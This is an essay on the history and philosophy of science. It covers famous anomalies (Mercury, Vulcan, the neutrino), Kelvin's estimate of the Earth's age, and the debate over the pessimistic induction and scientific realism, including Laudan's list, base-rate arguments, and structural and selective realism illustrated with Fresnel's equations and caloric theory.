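Le Verrier used the same argument, with equal skill, to predict Neptune and the nonexistent planet Vulcan. After the discovery of Neptune, some astronomers thought that small irregularities remained in the motions of the outer planets, and they searched for a ninth planet to explain them. They found Pluto, which is far too light to cause them. *Testing Big Bang Nucleosynthesis* attributes these irregularities to inaccurate data.

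| Anomaly | An explanation that failed | What resolved it |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon's orbit turns twice as fast as calculated | An extra term in the law of gravity | A better calculation |
| Jupiter speeds up and Saturn slows down | Newton's law is wrong | A better calculation |
| Uranus strays from its path | Gravity weakens far from the Sun | A new planet |
| The outer planets still seem slightly off course | A heavy ninth planet | Better data |
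| Mercury's perihelion moves too fast | Vulcan, dust, a new exponent | A new theory |

In 1859 the record favoured a hidden mass as the cause of Mercury's extra motion, and Le Verrier was right to look for one. The lack of sightings suggested another cause, but it counted only against a single large planet, and dust remained possible for decades. Astronomers knew the motion needed explaining, but the right explanation was an unknown unknown because nobody had yet thought of gravity as the curvature of spacetime.

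Physicists face a similar choice today. Berche and Medina compare dark matter to the extra planet and dark energy to a change in the law of gravity.

### Did physicists think they had finished?

The great physicists of the 1890s were more cautious in their original statements than a popular story suggests, though one statement comes close to the story's version. In the story, they declared physics complete just before relativity and quantum mechanics arrived. It is used to warn anyone who trusts current theories.

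Newcomb supposedly said in 1888 that "we are probably nearing the limit of all we can know about astronomy", but the quotation site Today in Science History has found no source for this wording. Carter and Carter (2010), in *Newcomb looked to astronomy's future*, trace the remark to a speech he gave in November 1887 and published the next year. In it he said that astronomers appeared "to be fast reaching the limits of our knowledge", but he had just warned against concluding that the age of great discoveries was over, and he went on to say that much remained to learn. He was also speaking of the old astronomy of positions and orbits, and he welcomed the new study of what stars are made of. But he accepted Newton's law without reservation at the time, five years after he had measured a discrepancy of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit.

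In 1894, Albert Michelson, the American physicist who had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, spoke at the opening of a laboratory in Chicago. He said in the speech, *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, that it was "never safe to affirm" that no greater marvels lay ahead. But he added that most of the grand underlying principles were probably established, and that an eminent physicist expected future truths in "the sixth place of decimals". People who quote the speech usually leave out the opening caution.

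Michelson went further in his 1903 book, writing that physicists had discovered all the more important fundamental laws and that the chance of new discoveries ever supplanting them was "exceedingly remote". *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* (Montambaux, 2026) defends the passage by noting that Michelson went on to say that more precise measurements would lead to discoveries. But Michelson expected those discoveries to explain apparent exceptions without overthrowing any law. He gave Neptune as an example but did not mention Mercury, whose orbit Newton's law of gravitation could not fully explain.

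If "supplanted" means "failed inside the tested range", Michelson has been right so far, because the laws he had in mind still work where physicists of his day had confirmed them. In the other two senses, he was shown to be wrong within about 25 years.

The most quoted claim that physics was complete, "there is nothing new to be discovered in physics now", is attributed to Lord Kelvin, the leading British physicist of the older generation, but Today in Science History has found no original source for it. In a lecture in April 1900, Kelvin said that two clouds obscured the theory of heat and light. In *Kelvin's clouds*, Passon (2021) checked 13 accounts of the lecture in textbooks and popular books and found errors in every one. Kelvin described the cloud concerning the Earth's motion through the ether as "very dense", and he never called the clouds small, though many writers say he did.

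The other cloud concerned the heat that gases absorb. According to the nineteenth-century equipartition theorem, every independent way a molecule can store energy holds the same average amount. A two-atom molecule has seven: three for moving through space, two for rotating and two for vibrating. The specific heat of a gas of such molecules, the energy needed to warm a fixed quantity by one degree, should therefore be 7R/2, where R is a constant. Experiments gave about 5R/2, as if the molecules did not vibrate. Twelve of Passon's 13 accounts replace this problem with the radiation from hot bodies, which Kelvin did not mention.

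Einstein pointed to the solution in 1907. A vibrating molecule can absorb energy only in fixed amounts, and at ordinary temperatures collisions rarely supply enough. The older theory still works where these amounts are small compared with the available energy, so its failure showed a limit outside the range where it had been tested. Quantum mechanics later replaced the older theory's account of what exists as well.

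Some physicists were complacent. Max Planck recalled in 1924 that his teacher Philipp von Jolly had described physics as nearly mature, and Steven Weinberg, whom Montambaux quotes, considered such attitudes widespread though not universal. But when James Clerk Maxwell raised the idea in 1871 that only decimal places remained, he did so to reject it. Kelvin identified the two areas where the revolutions came, though he had no idea what the new theories would be.

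### Kelvin's age of the Earth

Kelvin was much more confident about the age of the Earth. He assumed that it had begun as hot, molten rock and had been losing heat ever since. Mines get warmer with depth, and the longer a solid ball has been cooling, the more gradual this rise becomes. If T is the starting temperature, g the rise per unit of depth and κ a measure of how quickly heat spreads through rock, the age is:

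T² / (πκg²)

In 1862 Kelvin calculated that the Earth was a little under 100 million years old, assuming a starting temperature of 7,000°F, a rise of 1°F for every 50 feet of depth and a thermal diffusivity of 400 square feet per year. He allowed for anything from 20 to 400 million years because the properties of deep rock were uncertain. By 1897 he had better measurements of melting rock and had narrowed the range to 20 to 40 million. The true age is about 4.5 billion years, more than a hundred times his 1897 upper limit.

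Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong mainly because he assumed that the interior is rigid. His former assistant John Perry objected in 1895 that if hot material could circulate deep down, the Earth might be billions of years old. The usual explanation for Kelvin's error is that he did not know about radioactivity, which Henri Becquerel discovered in 1896. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde showed that radium constantly gives off heat, so the Earth had a source of warmth that Kelvin had left out. This destroyed his argument, but adding radioactive heat to his calculation changes the answer fairly little.

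The unknown source of heat mattered more for the Sun. Kelvin thought that the Sun shone by slowly shrinking, which could keep it going for only some tens of millions of years, and he treated this as separate support for a young Earth. The Sun actually runs on nuclear fusion. In 1862 he had rightly made an exception for sources of heat that nobody yet knew of, but this did not affect his numbers. His range narrowed over the next 35 years as his data improved, while the error came from factors missing from the calculation.

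None of this overturned the law of heat conduction, which engineers still use. Kelvin's result was not overturned in any of the three senses, because the error was in his description of the Earth and the Sun. An unknown unknown can make a precise conclusion wrong without affecting the theory used to reach it.

### Overthrows that never came

Lists of overturned theories, such as the one the philosopher Larry Laudan published in 1981, leave out laws that people wrongly expected to be overturned. For example, Clairaut doubted the law of gravity, and Niels Bohr, one of the founders of quantum theory, doubted the conservation of energy.

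In 1924 Bohr and two colleagues proposed that when light and atoms exchange energy, the total stays the same only on average over many events. Within a year Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger tested this in Berlin. They scattered X-rays off electrons and found that the scattered ray and the recoiling electron appeared together, as they should if each collision conserves energy. Bohr accepted the result.

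Soon he had a better reason for doubt. In beta decay, an atomic nucleus changes into another kind and throws out an electron. The two nuclei differ by a fixed amount of energy, so every electron should carry that amount. Instead, the electrons came out with every energy from almost nothing up to the maximum. In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster checked whether the electrons were losing energy on the way out of the material by measuring all the heat released in a sample of radioactive bismuth. They found only about a third of the maximum energy per decay, with the rest unaccounted for.

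Bohr suggested that energy was not conserved inside the nucleus. If he had been right, the law would have failed outside the range where it had been tested, since its earlier successes came from larger systems. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that a particle carried the missing energy away. Like Le Verrier, he kept the law and added something nobody had observed. Bohr gave up his proposal in 1936, and in 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected the particle, the neutrino.

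Pauli's particle went undetected for 26 years, and Vulcan for nearly 50 before most astronomers gave up on it. For decades, then, the failure to find either one did not show whether the law or the search was at fault. The neutrino had better support during the wait. Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory, which included the particle, correctly predicted how the electrons' energies were spread, whereas Vulcan explained only the motion that had led Le Verrier to propose it.

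## Does that record show that current theories will probably fall?

The pessimistic induction is the argument that, since past theories failed, present ones will probably fail too. It has three premises.

1. Many past theories were successful, often for a long time.
2. Most of those theories were false, and many described things that do not exist, such as the ether.
3. Present theories resemble past ones in the ways that matter.
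4. So most present theories are probably false too, however successful they are.

In 1981 the philosopher William Newton-Smith suggested a version with a time limit, in which scientists will find any theory to be false within about 200 years of its proposal (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). General relativity is 111 years old and the Standard Model a little over 50, so neither is old enough to be a counterexample.

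"False" can mean that a theory fails somewhere beyond the range in which it has been tested or that it is wrong about what exists, and people who use the argument usually mean the second. The record gives little reason to expect failure inside the tested range. The wave theory of light, for example, still predicts how light bends around obstacles.

### The "bankruptcy of science"

Writers were using this argument before relativity and quantum mechanics provided its best examples. In 1889 the critic Ferdinand Brunetière asked how anyone knew that the laws of nature would not soon be as forgotten as Descartes's vortices, the whirlpools of matter once thought to carry the planets. In 1893 Leo Tolstoy wrote that people had no right to think their own century an exception. He expected their descendants to regard some of its science much as his readers regarded medieval scholasticism. In 1895 Brunetière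 declared science at least partly bankrupt.

The physiologist Charles Richet replied that pessimists had a record of failure too. In 1823 two researchers failed to isolate the substance that colours blood and wrote that almost certainly nobody ever would, but forty years later somebody had.

Some physicists distrusted only theories about hidden things, because those had kept failing. They wanted to drop atoms and keep only the equations that describe what people observe. Ludwig Boltzmann, an Austrian physicist who defended atoms, answered that if the record was a reason to distrust atoms, it was also a reason to distrust the equations.

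Both sides turned out to be partly right. Relativity and quantum mechanics replaced the foundations of physics within just over thirty years of Tolstoy's essay. But by then Einstein and the French physicist Jean Perrin had convinced most of the doubters that atoms exist. Someone who applied the pessimistic argument to every theory of the 1890s would have correctly expected physicists to abandon the ether, but would also have wrongly expected them to abandon atoms.

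### Laudan's list

The argument returned in the 1970s. Mary Hesse argued from a "principle of no privilege", by which our own theories are as open to radical change as past ones were. Successive theories give conflicting answers about what the world is made of, so they can't all be true, and singling out ours as the true one would violate the principle. She concluded that they are all false. Her argument works only if the answers really conflict, but sometimes a later theory corrects an earlier one about the same things.

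Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher who then defended scientific realism, saw the argument as a threat. He wrote in 1978 that if none of the theoretical terms of fifty years ago named anything real, it will turn out that none of today's do either. He hoped to avoid this by letting a word like "electricity" stand for whatever causes electrical effects, so that scientists with very different theories could still be talking about the same thing. But this makes it too easy for a word to name something real. "Phlogiston", the name of a substance that burning things were supposed to give off, would stand for whatever makes things burn.

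The best-known version is by the American philosopher Larry Laudan. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, listed 12 theories that were once successful and well confirmed but whose central terms, as far as we can tell, name nothing. They include:

- the crystalline spheres that carried the planets in ancient and medieval astronomy
- the humoral theory of medicine, which explained illness by an imbalance of bodily fluids
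- the phlogiston theory of chemistry
- the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid
- the optical ether and the electromagnetic ether

The ether is Laudan's strongest case. Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow, which nobody expected, and a test confirmed it. Maxwell said the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Nineteenth-century atomic theory was right that atoms exist, but Laudan thought it had a much poorer record.

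Laudan added that for every highly successful past theory whose terms still seem to name something, one could find "half a dozen" whose terms do not. This six-to-one ratio is often quoted, but he introduced it with "I daresay" and reported no count. It isn't clear how anyone would count theories. He lists the optical and electromagnetic ethers separately, for example, but someone else might treat them as one theory or several.

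Several entries on the list are also poor guides to modern physics. The evidence for bodily humours was always far weaker than the evidence for general relativity. Other philosophers have since compiled lists with more impressive successes, such as Niels Bohr's correct prediction of the spectral lines of ionised helium from a model of the atom that physicists later abandoned. Cases like this are harder to dismiss because the science was mature and the prediction was precise.

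### A forecast, or an attack on success as a test

Realists often argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true (the *no-miracles argument*). Laudan was attacking this inference from success to truth. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, reconstructs the attack as follows. Suppose that success is a reliable sign of truth. Then most of today's successful theories are true. Past theories differ from them in important ways, so most past theories were false. But many of those past theories were successful too, so success is not a reliable sign of truth.

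This reasoning includes no prediction about current theories. As Saatsi notes, its conclusion could hold even if all our current theories were likely to be true. We would merely lack one popular reason for believing them. A pessimist who concludes that present theories are probably false must also assume that they don't differ from past ones in any way that bears on their truth, and that there is no other reliable sign of truth. The pessimist needs further assumptions to conclude that someone will replace them, since a theory can be false in ways that no feasible experiment would reveal.

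The philosopher Marc Lange identified a further problem with the forecast, which he called the turnover fallacy. Even if a company's ten-member board has had 240 changes of membership in ten years, most of its members may not be about to leave, because nine may have served throughout while the tenth seat changed hands 240 times. Similarly, a long list of discarded theories may come from a few fields where theories are often replaced. Lange's version of the induction would need a stronger premise, that at most times in the past, most of the theories then accepted were false. A list like Laudan's can't establish this, because it leaves out the theories that lasted.

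Some philosophers read Laudan's argument as a strict deduction: if realists say that all successful theories are true, one successful but false theory proves them wrong. But that reading makes the long history unnecessary, and realists rarely claim so much. Moti Mizrahi, a critic of the pessimistic induction, compares success to flight, which is a good sign that an animal is a bird even though kiwis are birds and cannot fly. If realists claim only that successful theories are usually true, the dispute is again about how often they are true.

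### When a good test gives mostly wrong answers

Lewis, in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, objects that even a long list of successful false theories doesn't show that success is a bad test for truth. The error resembles the one people make about medical tests when they ignore how rare the disease is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with invented figures. Suppose that only 1 theory in 50 is true, that true theories always succeed, and that 5% of false ones do. Out of 1,000 theories, the results are:

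| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 20 | 49 | 69 |
| Unsuccessful | 0 | 931 | 931 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 20 of the 69 successful theories are true, so a successful theory has about a 29% chance of being true, compared with 2% for theories overall. Success is still a good test here, because every true theory is successful and only 5% of false ones are. Most successful theories are false only because true theories are so rare.

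Even Laudan's ratio of six successful false theories for every successful true one is compatible with a test this good. If 1 theory in 121 is true, there are 120 false theories for each true one, and 5% of them, or six, succeed.

Lewis is right that the list doesn't refute success as a test, but in the example a successful theory is still probably false. To conclude that a successful theory today is probably true, Lewis needs true theories to have become more common. He argues that they have, because most current theories are successful. Suppose that 60% of current theories succeed and that false ones still do so only 5% of the time. Then about 58% of current theories, and about 96% of the successful ones, must be true.

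This depends on which theories we count. Saatsi objects that nobody can say what belongs in the class of false and unsuccessful theories. It might include every proposal in a journal or only those by eminent scientists. If we leave 900 of the 931 unsuccessful false theories out of the table, 49 of the remaining 80 false theories are successful, so a test that wrongly passed 5% of false theories now wrongly passes 61%, even though the successful theories haven't changed. Similarly, physicists mostly call a theory current because it has succeeded, so the high success rate of current theories may only reflect how physicists chose them.

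The no-miracles argument has the same weakness. *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* describes Colin Howson's point that realists are wrong to infer that a successful theory is probably true because false theories rarely succeed and true ones usually do. In the table, false theories rarely succeed and true ones always do, but a successful theory is still probably false. Neither side can infer from a theory's success how likely it is to be true without knowing the base rate of true theories, and there is no agreed way to measure that rate.

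### Forty theories picked at random

Laudan chose his examples because they suited his argument. Mizrahi tried to avoid this in 2013 by taking a random sample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he collected 124 instances of the word "theory" from various sources and picked 40 at random. About 72% were accepted theories, 15% were abandoned and 12% were still debated. Mizrahi concluded that, if we generalise from the record, it supports optimism more than pessimism.

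His random draw makes the 40 theories a fair sample of the 124, but nothing ensures that the 124 are a fair sample of all the successful theories in history. Modern sources naturally give more coverage to theories that people still use. Someone using the same method on the reference books of 1890 would also have found mostly theories accepted at the time, including Newton's law of gravity and the ether.

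The share of theories that scientists still accept today also does not show how long theories last. In a country whose population has grown very quickly, a large share of the people ever born may still be alive, even though all of them will eventually die. The sample does show that Laudan's ratio does not hold for theories in general, and that a different way of choosing examples can give the opposite impression. It provides very little evidence about fundamental physics, which has had only a few theories.

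### The growth of science

Ludwig Fahrbach, a German philosopher, argues that pessimists have looked at the wrong part of history. Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, uses the number of journal articles as a measure of scientific work. Over the past 300 years, the number published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years. If it doubles every d years, the share of all articles ever published that appeared in the last t years is:

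1 − 2^(−t/d)

If the number of published articles doubled every 20 years, about 96% of those published by 2010 had appeared since 1918. Fahrbach estimates more cautiously that scientists did at least 95% of all scientific work after 1915 and at least 80% after 1950.

All the theories on Laudan's list fell more than a century ago, when scientists had done less than 5% of that work. The theory of light changed several times between 1700 and the 1930s and has been stable since. On a timeline where equal lengths stand for equal amounts of work, those changes are close together near the start, followed by a long period of stability. Fahrbach thinks we should extrapolate from this timeline because more work generally means more and better tests.

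His examples of successful theories that have been stable for the last 50 to 80 years include evolution, E = mc², the claim that bacteria or viruses cause infectious diseases, and the claim that the universe contains billions of galaxies. He challenges pessimists to find even one or two equally successful theories that scientists accepted during that period and later abandoned.

Laudan had already offered a counterexample: geologists were successful between about 1920 and 1960, although most of them believed that continents do not move sideways. Physicists have since given up the Standard Model's original assumption that neutrinos have no mass. Fahrbach could reply that he allows for one or two exceptions, or that these theories were not among the most successful. But he admits he has no worked-out definition of success, and without one it is hard to say what would count against his view.

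His examples are also of very different kinds. The existence of billions of galaxies is a fairly direct result of observation, and it could survive almost any change in fundamental physics. His list includes neither general relativity nor the Standard Model. Yet Fahrbach predicts, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that everything our best theories imply about observations scientists will ever make is true. For general relativity, this would mean that scientists will never observe the theory failing, even outside the range tested so far, and many physicists expect to find such a failure.

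### What someone could have said in 1890

K. Brad Wray, a philosopher of science, replied in 2013 that earlier generations could have made the same argument. In 1950 people could have dismissed the failures before 1890 as belonging to the early days of science, and in 1890 they could have dismissed those before 1830. The mathematics of exponential growth supports his reply, because if scientific work doubles every 20 years, then at any date the previous 60 years contain seven-eighths of all the work done so far. So a physicist in 1890 could have said correctly that most scientific work dated from after 1830, and wrongly concluded that Newton's law of gravity and the ether were safe.

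This refutes the idea that growth alone makes the present special, but some past optimism was justified. A biologist in 1890 who expected the theory of evolution to last was right, and so was a physicist who said that sound consists of waves in the air. In the encyclopedia's summary of Wray's argument, the theories of 1890 to 1950 also failed. But general relativity and quantum mechanics both date from those years and are still in use, so an optimist in 1950 would have done rather well.

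Defenders of current science object that Wray treats every period as equally far from the truth. They say his reasoning absurdly implies that general relativity is as likely to fall as Aristotle's crystalline spheres were, despite the much stronger evidence for general relativity. A better test is Newton's law of gravity, which in 1890 also had far stronger evidence than the spheres and was overturned 25 years later.

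In *The Absolute and Relative Pessimistic Inductions*, Park (2019) argues that pessimists face a dilemma. If they argue from theories that scientists dropped before the twentieth century, their examples are sound but too unlike today's theories. If they argue from theories that scientists accepted during the twentieth century, their examples are similar enough, but most of those theories are still accepted. Pessimists reply that the old theories were also better than the ones before them. Park compares this reasoning to the mistake of inferring that heating water from 99°C to 100°C will make no difference because heating it from 98°C to 99°C didn't make it boil.

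The kettle example shows that a run of failures can end suddenly. But we expect water to boil at 100°C because we know about boiling points, and we know of no level of success beyond which theories stop being overturned. Park's dilemma is more persuasive, although it leaves out the age of the theories. Newton's law stood for more than two centuries, so the fact that a theory from the 1970s has survived until now is weak evidence that it is more durable. Fahrbach would say that fifty years of modern science contain far more tests than two centuries of earlier science, but whether that is true depends on how much of the additional work tests theories.

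### More work, higher standards, new methods

Florian Müller, another critic of Fahrbach, argued in 2015 that scientific work has diminishing returns. Establishing the basic results of a field usually takes much less time than making progress once the field is advanced, so twice as many articles need not mean twice as much progress. Publishing is also easier now than it was in the seventeenth century. The history of gravity supports Müller, since no number of observations at the precision of 1700 would have revealed the problem with Mercury's orbit. Physicists learn more from tests at a new precision or under new conditions than from a much larger number of repetitions. So the number of articles can't show how well scientists have tested a particular theory, though today's best theories may still have passed far more severe tests than their predecessors.

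Gerald Doppelt defended that possibility in 2007. He thinks realists should consider only the best current theories, which have met standards of success that earlier theories could not have met, because earlier scientists did not know about many of the phenomena involved. One objection is that the best past theories also met the highest standards of their day, and future theories may meet higher ones. Doppelt answers that standards change more slowly than theories do, so we have less reason to expect them to rise again soon.

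Even if Doppelt is right about that, a theory can fall without any change in standards. Mercury's orbit counted against Newton's law by the standards of Newton's own followers. The philosopher Mario Alai also objects that Doppelt can't explain the correct predictions of past theories without admitting that those theories were partly true. In a passage Park quotes, Alai adds that scientific methods improved a great deal between AD 100 and 1700, yet people still held many wrong theories at the end of that period. Doppelt does show that a pessimist can't treat all successful theories as equally well supported, but he doesn't show that current theories are supported well enough to last.

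Roush, in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, shifts attention from theories to the people who believe them. The evidence that refuted phlogiston has no bearing on quantum theory, which is about something else. But past scientists, like present ones, formed their beliefs on the basis of evidence. So the pessimist must argue that past scientists were unreliable and that this is a reason to think present scientists are about as unreliable. Roush accepts that this would matter if it were established, because someone who has been right only half the time about a certain kind of question should not be 99% sure of the next answer.

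Roush denies that anyone has established from this record that current theories will probably fall. Her reason is that scientific methods have changed. Scientists now use control groups, random assignment, computers and a large body of statistics, all of which catch errors that earlier methods missed. When a new case differs from the old ones in a way that affects the outcome, we can't simply extend the old pattern to it. Roush thinks the pessimist must show that the new methods are no more reliable than the old.

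The natural reply is that past scientists also had newer methods than their predecessors and still went wrong. Roush answers that the change of method broke the induction in their case too, so there was never a good induction from earlier failures to theirs, or from theirs to ours. But a change of method doesn't by itself break the induction. If a company buys new forecasting software every year and its forecasts are badly wrong every year, the newness of this year's software is not much of a reason to ignore the record. Evidence that the new software corrects the errors that spoiled the old forecasts would be a better reason.

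Roush does say where to look for such evidence. The pessimist's best case would be a theory whose immediate predecessor failed and whose supporters used no better methods than the predecessor's supporters had. She considers special relativity, which says that the speed of light is the same for all observers in steady motion. Its predecessor implied that the speed would vary. According to Roush, people had mostly assumed this because it fitted their other theories, whereas Michelson and his colleague Edward Morley tested it by experiment. This difference in methods is a reason to trust the claim about light, and it would still be one if every other theory in history had failed. But she thinks scientists "have not gotten very far" in earning confidence that their most general theories are true.

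She also shows that a person can expect some theories to fall without doubting any one of them very much. Someone who is 95% confident of each of 59 independent claims should think there is only about a 5% chance that all of them are true. Fahrbach distinguishes a strong version of the induction, which predicts that most current theories will fall, from a weak one, which predicts only that a significant share will. The weak version needs far less evidence, but it is still a problem for anyone who can't tell which theories will fall.

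### What would make theories alike?

Pessimistic induction works best when there are many similar cases. Fahrbach describes a review of 49 highly cited medical studies that had reported a treatment worked. Later studies of similar or better quality contradicted 16% of them and found weaker effects for another 16%. It is reasonable to expect that the next highly cited study has a similar chance of being contradicted or followed by weaker results, because such studies use much the same methods and go wrong for much the same reasons.

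On Norton's account, every good induction depends on a fact about its subject, such as the fact that samples of an element generally share a melting point. It is harder to say what the humoral theory, the ether and the Standard Model share that would make them fail at a similar rate. Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, cites the philosopher Elay Shech's charge that the pessimistic induction has no such fact behind it and is at best weak. If Shech is right, "successful theory" is more like "wax", which names many different substances, than like "bismuth", which names a single element.

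Shech's charge seriously weakens an induction over the whole of science. It also applies to Mizrahi's optimistic generalisation from 40 assorted theories, which needs the same kind of fact to support it. But it still allows narrower inductions. The successive theories of light were all attempts to infer what light is from how it behaves, and several quite different answers fitted much of that behaviour. This fact about the subject gives some reason to doubt the present account of what light is, but no reason to doubt that light will go on behaving as the equations predict.

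Gyenis uses the same approach to defend a kind of optimism. He argues that later theories in physics have kept the ability of earlier ones to distinguish observably different situations, and probably will continue to, because physicists are very unlikely to discard a theory completely if they would lose an ability that no other theory provides. Gyenis points out that this is compatible with pessimism about whether theories correctly describe what exists, since physicists can replace every entity in a theory and still distinguish everything they could before. His argument implies that physicists are unlikely to lose the successful predictions they already have. But because it relies on what physicists choose to keep, it does not rule out failure inside the tested range through a change in nature itself.

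There is also a more direct reason to expect change in general relativity or the Standard Model. Physicists cannot yet combine the two, so at least one of them probably stops being accurate where gravity and quantum effects are both strong. This reason does not depend on past theories having failed.

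## What survives when a theory is replaced?

Many realists accept that most successful past theories were false as wholes. They reply to the pessimistic induction that those theories were partly right, that the right parts produced the success, and that later theories kept those parts. If so, the historical record gives a reason to trust some parts of current physics, provided that someone can identify them. Both sides agree that the old predictions usually still hold where people had tested them, so the dispute mostly concerns what the replaced theories said exists.

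### Fresnel's equations

When light strikes a window, some of it bounces off and the rest goes in. Fresnel worked out the proportions in the 1820s. Let i be the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the glass, and j the same angle for the bent ray inside. Fresnel took light to be a sideways vibration. If the vibration is parallel to the surface, the size of the reflected vibration, as a fraction of the incoming one, is:

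r = −sin(i − j) / sin(i + j)

The minus sign means the vibration reverses direction, and the brightness depends on r². For ordinary glass and an angle of 45°, j is about 28° and r is −0.30, so the glass reflects about 9% of this light. A similar equation with tangents covers light vibrating at right angles to this. The glass reflects less than 1% of that light at 45°, and none at about 56°.

Fresnel derived the first equation from two assumptions about the ether. Let t be the size of the vibration that enters the glass. The ether on the two sides of the surface moves together, so 1 + r = t. The energy that arrives also equals the energy that leaves. Fresnel supposed that the ether is denser inside glass, which turns the energy condition into:

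(1 − r²) cot i = t² cot j

Dividing this by the first condition leaves (1 − r) cot i = t cot j, and the two conditions together give Fresnel's equation for r.

In Maxwell's theory, light consists of electric and magnetic fields, and the part of each field parallel to the surface must be the same on both sides. This means that 1 + r = t for the electric field and (1 − r) cot i = t cot j for the magnetic field. These are the same two equations as in the older theory, so they have the same solution, although r and t now stand for the strength of a field instead of the movement of a medium.

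Fresnel's results would even have been wrong if the ether had behaved like an ordinary solid. When the vibration is partly perpendicular to the surface, a solid's perpendicular motion would also have to be the same on both sides of the surface. Fresnel left this condition out, and his correct equation for such vibrations violates it.

Maxwell and his followers went on believing in an ether until Einstein's work of 1905, according to Wright (2017) in *Fresnel's Laws, ceteris paribus*. Wright therefore says that philosophers badly distort the history when they tell this story as though Maxwell had replaced the ether with a field. Wright also points out that Fresnel's laws hold only in particular circumstances. For example, very intense laser light changes how glass responds to it, and the equations then need corrections. So Fresnel's equations have survived two changes in what physicists thought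 light was, but they too stop being accurate somewhere beyond the range where Fresnel tested them.

### Only the relations?

In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré used Fresnel's theory of light to answer people who said science was bankrupt. He wrote that Fresnel aimed to predict what light does, and that Fresnel's equations still did this whether or not there was an ether. He thought the equations were more than recipes because they express "true relations" between real things, and that such relations are all anyone can know about those things. Physicists now called an electric current what they had once called a motion, but Poincaré thought this only replaced one image with another.

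In 1989 the British philosopher John Worrall revived this view as *structural realism*. Structural realists believe that the mathematics of a successful theory correctly describes how things in the world are related, but they take no position on what those things are. Worrall thought this view offered "the best of both worlds" (Stemeroff 2022). It explains why theories succeed, and it is compatible with physicists repeatedly changing their minds about what exists.

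In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman found a serious problem with one version of structural realism. Any seven objects can be listed in pairs that form a cycle, like the days of the week. That list counts as a relation, so "these seven objects stand in some relation with this pattern" is true of any seven objects. In the same way, a purely structural claim about hidden things must be true if its observable consequences are right and the world contains enough things, so it adds almost nothing to the predictions. Structural realists can answer that they mean only real physical relations, such as causing or attracting, but knowing which kind of relation it is means knowing more than structure.

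Fresnel's equations are also an unusually favourable example, since they passed into the next theory unchanged, whereas Newton's law of gravity survives only as an approximation to general relativity. Physicists might also keep old equations simply because they are useful. The philosopher Stathis Psillos, whom Stemeroff quotes, called this "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". Useful equations must match how light behaves, but that alone doesn't show that they correctly describe anything that causes the behaviour.

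### Which assumptions earn belief?

Psillos and the philosopher Philip Kitcher both wanted to keep more than the mathematics. In the 1990s they independently developed *selective realism*, the view that a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory that helped produce it. Kitcher distinguished the things a theory's explanations use from the things that apparently must exist for the explanations to be true. On this view, the ether belonged to the second group, so the success of the wave theory was never evidence for it.

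According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Psillos proposed a criterion in 1999 for when a successful prediction justifies believing a hypothesis. The theory's other assumptions must be unable to yield the prediction without the hypothesis, and no other available hypothesis could replace it. A replacement would have to be consistent with those other assumptions and not invented just to yield the prediction.

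Timothy Lyons objected in 2006 that a hypothesis can help produce a prediction whether or not it has a substitute. He also complained that Psillos did not specify when the substitute has to be available. If "available" means somebody has already thought of it, an unconceived alternative can't count against a hypothesis. In Fresnel's day nobody could describe a wave without a medium to carry it, so his contemporaries could easily have concluded that the ether passed Psillos's test.

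Vickers (2016), in *Understanding the selective realist defence against the PMI* (the pessimistic meta-induction, or pessimistic induction), offers a test that doesn't require imagining a rival theory. A successful prediction gives no reason to believe an assumption that contributed to it only by implying a weaker assumption that would have been enough. For example, someone who believes a crowded lift is 50 kilograms over its limit will correctly predict that it won't move. But the prediction requires only that the lift is overloaded, so its success is no evidence for the figure of 50 kilograms.

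Bohr's prediction of the spectrum of ionised helium passes the same test. Bohr assumed that an electron can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, each with its own energy. But the frequency of a spectral line depends on the difference between two of those energies, not on the shape of the orbits, so the prediction needs only the weaker assumption that an electron can have only certain energies. Physicists still accept that assumption, although they have given up the orbits. Vickers thinks that Bohr could have noticed at the time that the weaker assumption was enough, and could even have predicted that physicists would give up the orbits. Bohr could have seen that his calculation never used the orbits even if he couldn't conceive of an electron with a definite energy and no orbit.

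The test can't always identify which assumption to doubt because, as Vickers admits, it may be possible to weaken either of two assumptions but not both together. It is also unclear how far the weakening should go. He allows that only very abstract structure may be left, and weakening that slightly further would leave only the prediction.

### Caloric

Supporters of the caloric theory thought heat was a fluid that nothing could create or destroy. Laplace held this theory when he corrected Newton's formula for the speed of sound. Newton's formula takes the square root of pressure divided by density, which gives 280 metres per second for air at 0°C, but the measured speed is about 331. Laplace realised that a sound wave squeezes the air too quickly for the resulting heat to escape, and that the trapped heat makes the air springier. With modern figures, his correction multiplies the pressure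 in the formula by 1.4, which gives 331.

Laplace thought that compressing air in a sound wave released caloric, but his correction to the calculated speed of sound requires only that the heat has no time to escape. Psillos argued that this was typical of the caloric theory. Its successes could be derived from weaker assumptions, so in his view they had never supported the claim that heat is a fluid.

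Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines is a harder case. In 1824 Carnot argued that no engine can get more work out of heat than a reversible engine running between the same two temperatures. A more efficient engine could drive the reversible one backwards, return all the heat to the boiler and still have work left over, which would be perpetual motion. His argument relied on the false assumption that heat passes through an engine undiminished, like water over a mill wheel. An engine actually turns some of the heat into work.

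Poincaré describes how the German physicist Rudolf Clausius later separated Carnot's principle from this mistake, as a gardener "lops off dead branches". But Clausius also had to add a new principle, that heat does not pass from cold to hot by itself. Once heat can turn into work, a better engine would no longer produce energy from nothing, so conservation of energy alone could not rule it out.

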